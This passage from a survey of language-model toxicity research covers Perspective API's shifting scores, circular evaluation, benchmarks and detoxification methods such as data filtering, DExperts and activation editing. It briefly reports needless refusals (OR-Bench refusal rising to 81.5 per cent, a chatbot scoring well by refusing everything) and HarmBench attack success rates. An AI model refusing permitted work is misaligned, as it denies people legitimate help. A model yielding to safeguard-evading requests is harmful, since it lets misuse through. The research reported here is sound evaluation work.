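The same study suggests that developers still have reason to measure toxicity. Kini and colleagues compared open chat models with versions given further training in step-by-step reasoning, which improved their mathematics but made their output more toxic. On the challenging prompts, the expected toxicity score rose from 17.7 to 41.9 per cent in models trained on written-out reasoning, and it was still 40.9 per cent when the instructions forbade toxic language. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, led to a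 smaller rise, to 31.4 per cent.

### A classifier that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions, so the same text could get different scores in different years. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, EMNLP 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49 per cent fall, although its counts work out at 46 per cent. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

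The new scores may have been more accurate, since providers retrain such tools partly to correct known biases, but comparing them with older scores can mislead. A researcher who tested a new method in 2023 and copied a rival's result from a 2020 paper could report an improvement that came entirely from changes to the classifier. GPT-3's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 50 per cent in 2020 and 31 per cent in *DecodingTrust*, and the classifier's retraining probably explains much of the difference.

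Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of the 37 models then in HELM, which had been public for only about six months. They could do this because the Stanford team had published every output. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the results of 13 models changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. Many models had such close scores that a small change reordered them. The least toxic models, many of them from Cohere, where all four researchers worked, hardly moved.

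The topic and the task also affect results. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, had GPT-4o rewrite prompts to fit subjects such as finance and chemical engineering. Perspective then flagged fewer continuations from five older chat models. Gugg and colleagues conclude that specialist vocabulary hides toxicity from the classifier, but the rewriting may also have made the prompts milder or led the models to write more soberly. Perspective flagged more outputs when the models summarised toxic prompts instead of continuing them. This is partly to be expected, because a faithful summary of an insulting text may repeat the insult.

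### One tool for filtering, training and grading

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are general critiques. Of the rest, 83 compare Perspective with other detectors, 50 measure toxicity in online discussions, 29 filter training data for language models and 61 evaluate the models' output.

These uses can reinforce one another's errors. Suppose a developer removes every document that Perspective flags, trains a model on the rest and then grades the model with Perspective. The filter leaves veiled insults in the data, the model can learn to write them, and the final test misses them again. The filter also removes harmless text in African American English, and a model that avoids the dialect as a result may get a better score. Researchers have also used Perspective both to label the training data for new detectors and detoxification methods and to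 judge how well these worked. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity based on a reading of the literature and have not measured its effect.

Gehman and colleagues treated a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, in line with Jigsaw's documentation. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading because Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic, unlike any real collection. The labels also did not quite match the public definition of toxicity, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. The annotators' instructions required only one or the other.

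Researchers still had good reasons to use Perspective. It was free, handled 18 languages and usually returned a score within a tenth of a second. Human annotators could not have read the millions of texts involved, and repeated exposure to abuse can harm them. Perspective also outperformed academic models in tests on real posts. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, shared training data, reported the classifier's errors on identity terms, and ran a public competition to reduce those errors. Few commercial providers are as open. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this openness is one reason Perspective has been criticized so much, and that closed competitors may be worse. The HELM team chose it over newer detectors because other researchers had already studied its faults.

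Gehman and colleagues acknowledged the risks from the start. Three of them judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88 per cent. Agreement was 80 per cent for 100 texts written by GPT-2, so the classifier seems to have been less reliable on the kind of text that the test measures. They warned that it relied too much on swear words and slurs, could miss subtler abuse, and limited the conclusions that could be drawn about a detoxification method. Many later papers used the scores with less caution.

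After 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective or repeat an old measurement. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check some older results and to compare a replacement with Perspective on the same texts, but not to score a new model.

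Researchers have already begun to use different classifiers. Two February 2026 papers on making models less toxic both use the challenging prompts, but *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) measures toxicity with Perspective and *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) with the open classifier Detoxify, so their scores are not directly comparable. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed version numbers.

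### Tests that followed

Later tests cover problems that RealToxicityPrompts leaves out, including veiled abuse and toxicity in other languages. ToxiGen (2022) addresses veiled abuse with 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, and *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) notes that filters looking for openly toxic words miss many of the hateful ones. PolygloToxicityPrompts (2024) extends the original design to 17 languages with 425,000 prompts taken from real text. Some of these prompts are longer, which can draw out more toxic text, according to *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026). The seven chat models in *Apertus 1.5* scored between 3.7 and 7.9 per cent on PolygloToxicityPrompts, several times their rates on the English test.

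A chatbot could get a perfect toxicity score by refusing every request. XSTest (NAACL 2024) checks for needless refusals using the same method as HateCheck, and Paul Röttger led both projects. Its 250 safe prompts resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). A good model answers these and refuses the 200 unsafe prompts included for contrast. Developers of guard models also use XSTest, and *AprielGuard* (2025) includes a version with chatbots' answers added.

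In the Apertus team's results on OR-Bench, a similar test, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model refused 3.6 per cent of the prompts in the hard part after its first round of instruction training and 81.5 per cent after later rounds meant to make it safer. Some of these prompts should be refused, so the rise is more informative than the final figure.

Other benchmarks cover hate as one hazard among many. BeaverTails sorts more than 333,000 question-answer pairs into 14 categories of harm. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons maintains in numbered versions, has 12 categories, from violent crime to hate. HarmBench tests whether a model will help with any of 510 harmful behaviours, and *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes it as the first standard framework for automated attacks on models' safeguards.

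The results in *Apertus 1.5* show why developers wanted these wider tests. The HarmBench column gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, including some written to get around a model's safeguards. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts (subset, Llama Guard 3) | PolygloToxicityPrompts | HarmBench (two parts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 0.2 | 4.7 | 35.2 |
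| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.5 | 7.9 | 26.5 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 0.2 | 3.7 | 31.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 0.5 | 7.0 | 29.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1 | 6.3 | 39.2 |

Qwen3.5 9B and Apertus 1.5 8B scored the same on RealToxicityPrompts, but harmful requests succeeded about 16 times as often with Apertus.

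## Reducing toxic output: data filtering, further training and steering during generation

Developers can reduce a language model's toxicity by filtering its training data, training it further, or steering its choice of words as it generates text. In the RealToxicityPrompts paper, Gehman and colleagues tried several forms of further training and steering on GPT-2. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

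| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Banned-word list | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Raising the odds of "non-toxic" words | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Blocking GPT-2 from using any word on a public list of profanity and slurs did little to reduce toxic output, presumably because word lists miss veiled insults. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents worked much better. Training on toxic documents instead raised the toxicity score on non-toxic prompts to 0.77.

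PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a small classifier that scores toxicity from GPT-2's internal state, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. Before each word, PPLM makes a small change to those numbers, calculated to lower the toxicity score. Each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25.

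Taking fewer samples by itself lowers PPLM's score. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, the figure for 25 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(25/10) ≈ 0.37

Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true figure lies between 0.17 and 0.37, and PPLM may not have beaten further training. Later tests with 25 continuations gave conflicting results. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, found almost no benefit on a larger version of GPT-2 (0.518 with PPLM and 0.520 without). Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a clear benefit on their own model (0.25 with PPLM and 0.44 without). PPLM's effect seems to depend heavily on its settings.

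None of the detoxification methods that Gehman and colleagues tested reliably prevented toxic output. For 327 prompts, every model, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more.

### Filtering the training data

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained three more models on versions of C4 that left out documents scoring above a chosen Perspective threshold.

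| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Only 0.6 per cent of C4 documents have a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so even the loosest filter mostly removed text below the threshold for toxicity. The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted ordinary web text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage was 34.9 per cent, down from 50.1 per cent without filtering. Annotators still found its writing about as grammatical and easy to understand as that of a model trained without filtering.

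Filtering the training data worsened the model's predictions more for text about some groups than for text about others. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Without filtering, the loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss on tweets in African American English was already higher than on tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 and 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

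The team also asked people to judge the models' output, with at least three annotators for each text. They too found the detoxified models less toxic on average. But among the few texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75, annotators found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification they judged most of these texts not toxic. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". A developer who tried to lower the score further might mainly teach the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

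Prompts in African American English gave a similar result. According to Perspective, after the strictest filtering they led to toxic text more often than prompts in white-aligned English (0.22 versus 0.14). Human annotators found no clear difference, although they judged only 100 texts for each model and dialect.

C4's creators had already applied a cruder filter, deleting every page that contained a word from a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs, whatever the context. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this filter removed about 42 per cent of documents in African American English, compared with about 6 per cent of those in white-aligned English. African American English makes up only 0.07 per cent of the documents in C4.

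Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising abuse. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) found that filtering training data for toxicity made models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at identifying toxicity and at some other tasks. Welbl and colleagues saw a smaller effect. A toxicity classifier built on their strictly filtered model had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model.

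In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the training data of a one-billion-parameter model. The model became more toxic, but steering its internal state then removed the toxicity more effectively than in a model trained on cleaner data. They argue that a model trained on enough toxic examples learns to represent toxicity separately from other things, so steering can suppress it with less damage.

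The case for filtering is strongest for a base model that its developer will release without further training. Filtering doesn't slow the model down, and it leaves less toxic material for a prompt to bring out. The case is weaker for a chatbot, which will get further training anyway and may have to recognise abuse to respond to it well.

A light filter looks like a reasonable compromise. Removing documents with a toxicity score above 0.2 cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by more than a third. It barely raised the model's loss on the least toxic documents (from 2.30 to 2.33), but raised its loss on toxic documents much more (from 2.62 to 3.16). These experiments used small models, so the best threshold may differ for large ones. Dan and colleagues report that developers now often combine toxicity classifiers with filters for language and quality. They warn that in multilingual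 data such classifiers can mistake local idioms, reclaimed slurs and dialect for abuse.

### Further training and human preferences

Further training on non-toxic text takes far less computing than training a new model, but it reduced toxicity probability only from 0.52 to 0.36 in the larger GPT-2 that Liu and colleagues tested. This training shows the model good examples but doesn't teach it which of two possible answers is better.

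In training on human preferences, people compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that InstructGPT wrote about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. *DecodingTrust* later found a similar weakness in GPT-4.

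Preference training nevertheless became the standard method for chatbots, likely in part because it makes a model more helpful as well as less toxic and does not slow down generation. The large gap between base and chat models on RealToxicityPrompts suggests that preference training works much better now than in 2022, although the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

Chat models can still write a lot of toxic text when a prompt leads them towards it. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, gave four small chat models prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of mostly veiled abuse. Between 34 and 40 per cent of the replies scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

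Zhang and colleagues then had each model rewrite its own toxic output. The model first listed expressions in its output that it classified as toxic. Whenever one of these came up again, it checked the whole sentence and rewrote it if necessary. This produced pairs of toxic and rewritten sentences without human labelling. The team trained each model on its pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the rewritten sentences more likely relative to the toxic ones while keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

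| Model | Toxic replies before | Toxic replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% | 13.7% |

Training on human-written pairs helped less, reducing the figure for Llama 3.1 only to 27.8 per cent. But the self-made pairs came from ToxiGen prompts, as did the test, whereas the human-written pairs did not. When Zhang and colleagues gave a rival automatic method the same 6,000 prompts, their own method did better by only three percentage points on Llama 3.2 (11.4 per cent toxic, compared with 14.4 per cent).

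Another approach is to rewrite toxic training text instead of deleting it. In *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters rewrites hateful posts while a smaller model, trained on the original posts, steers it away from toxic words. The system produces several versions of each post and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity in meaning to the original.

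Shao and colleagues further trained four existing models on the rewritten posts and tested them with ToxiGen prompts. For the types of hate covered by the training posts, toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, and from 0.59 to 0.16 for LLaMA2-7B. OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B also improved greatly. The abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting score as 0.42, but that is the score of two rival methods. Most of the improvement came from the steering, since GPT2-XL still scored 0.48 when the rewriting relied on prompts alone.

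GPT2-XL's output became more repetitive, with its score for varied word pairs falling from 0.43 to 0.22. For LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and researchers often use it to judge fluency; lower is better. The team used the Detoxify classifier both to choose the rewrites and to grade the trained models, so some of the improvement may reflect that classifier's blind spots. They propose the method for cleaning pretraining data but have not yet trained a model from scratch on data cleaned this way.

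### Steering during generation

The simplest way to reduce toxicity during generation is to discard toxic drafts. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations with their unfiltered model, stopping as soon as a separate classifier gave one a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, they kept the lowest-scoring one. This cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05 without retraining the language model, whereas their strictest data filter reached only 0.17. Guard models that check a chatbot's answers work similarly.

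DExperts, which Liu and colleagues presented at ACL in 2021, changes the odds of each word before the model chooses it. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments (the "expert") and another on about 160,000 toxic ones (the "anti-expert"). For every possible next word, each model produces a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more likely word. DExperts adjusts the base model's logits *z* as follows:

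*z*′ = *z* + *a*(*z*_expert − *z*_antiexpert)

The constant *a* sets the strength of the steering. The softmax function then turns the adjusted logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

Suppose the base model is choosing between an insult and a neutral word and gives both a logit of 0, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. The expert's logit minus the anti-expert's is −1.5 for the insult and +0.5 for the neutral word. With *a* = 2, the adjusted logits are −3 and +1, and the probability of the insult is:

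e^(−3) / (e^(−3) + e^1) ≈ 0.018

The insult's probability has fallen from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the expert and anti-expert assign a word the same probability, its logit doesn't change. DExperts also chooses only from words that are already plausible under the base model, which helps keep the text fluent.

With *a* = 2, toxicity probability for the larger GPT-2 fell from 0.520 to 0.128 on non-toxic prompts, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. The method needs the model's word probabilities but not its internal state, so it also worked on Ada, a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could reach only through OpenAI's service. Human raters found a smaller difference than these scores suggest, judging DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10 per cent more often than the reverse. This may be partly because they compared single continuations, not the worst of 25.

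DExperts took about two to four times as long as GPT-2 alone, depending on the size of the expert models. PPLM took 25 seconds per continuation on the same hardware, while the slowest version of DExperts took a third of a second.

When Surana and colleagues repeated the DExperts experiment on the smallest GPT-2 in 2026, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2 per cent to zero. Their version was about ten times slower than GPT-2 alone, so the slowdown depends a good deal on the implementation. With ToxiGen prompts, 1.5 per cent of continuations were still toxic, which they attribute to veiled hate speech that the anti-expert had not learned to recognise. But they did not run unmodified GPT-2 on the same prompts, so their result doesn't show how much DExperts helped there.

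Steering can also make a model worse at handling the language of minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested further training, PPLM, output filtering and GeDi, which steers GPT-2 with a smaller language model. They compared non-toxic tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and collected tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those mentioning minorities. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at a very strong setting.

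Xu and colleagues also had the models continue 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with plain GPT-2's. The crowdworkers found that all four methods made the model more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English, and stronger steering made the gap larger. The methods are trained on labels with a dialect bias, so they steer the model away from the dialect as well as from abuse.

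Perplexity and loss can miss this kind of harm when the method is output filtering. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter lets every text through with probability at least *ε*, it cannot raise the loss per token by more than −ln(*ε*)/*n*, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of texts about women, the loss for a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6/100, or about 0.05. That increase looks negligible, although the model has almost stopped writing about women. Researchers therefore need to read or count what a filtered model produces.

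### Editing the model's internal state

Several methods from 2026 return to PPLM's idea of changing the internal state, but do most of the work in advance. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* starts from toxic text that the model itself has written and finds the words responsible by removing them one at a time. It then identifies the few directions in the model's final layer that do most to make those words likely. As the model writes, the program removes part of its internal state along these directions:

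*h*′ = *h* − *βPh*

Here *h* is the internal state, *P* picks out the part of *h* that lies along the toxic directions, and *β* sets how much of that part to remove. The rest of *h* is unchanged.

On the challenging prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the average Detoxify score of Mistral-7B fell from 50.4 to 31.4 per cent, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 9.2. Accuracy on seven general tasks hardly changed. Applying the edit only when a classifier predicted toxicity lowered the score further, to 28.6 per cent, with a perplexity of 8.6. GPT-J-6B and a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions also improved, but GPT-2 Medium did not (54.3 and 53.9 per cent). The paper attributes this to the model's small size, but size can't be the whole explanation, because an older editing method, DETOX, reduced the same model's score to 24.5 per cent.

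In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edit individual attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each earlier word influences the next. They estimate how far each head is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that toxic text appears when the head is active in a certain way and not otherwise. They then shift the activity of the highest-scoring heads towards what is typical for those heads on non-toxic text.

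Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. On ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences, Llama's average toxicity score fell from 0.48 to 0.36. An older method, which selects heads by how well their activity predicts toxicity, reached 0.38, so the causal analysis added little for Llama. It made a bigger difference for Qwen-7B, which scored 0.38 with it and 0.43 with the older method. The human evaluation covered only 60 texts and two annotators. The share they judged toxic fell from 24.0 to 18.4 per cent, a difference of about three texts.

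A toxicity score is not enough on its own, because a model can score low simply by producing text that barely makes sense. Doubling both the number of heads edited and the strength of the edit lowered Llama's toxicity score on ParaDetox to 0.01, but it also lowered the fluency rating from 1.47 to 0.45 and more than doubled perplexity.

It is unclear how much these edits would improve a current commercial chatbot. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and most of the other models in the 2026 experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Commercial chatbots are much larger, have had far more preference training and often use separate guard models. Only their developers can edit their internal state, so outside researchers must test these methods on models with public weights.
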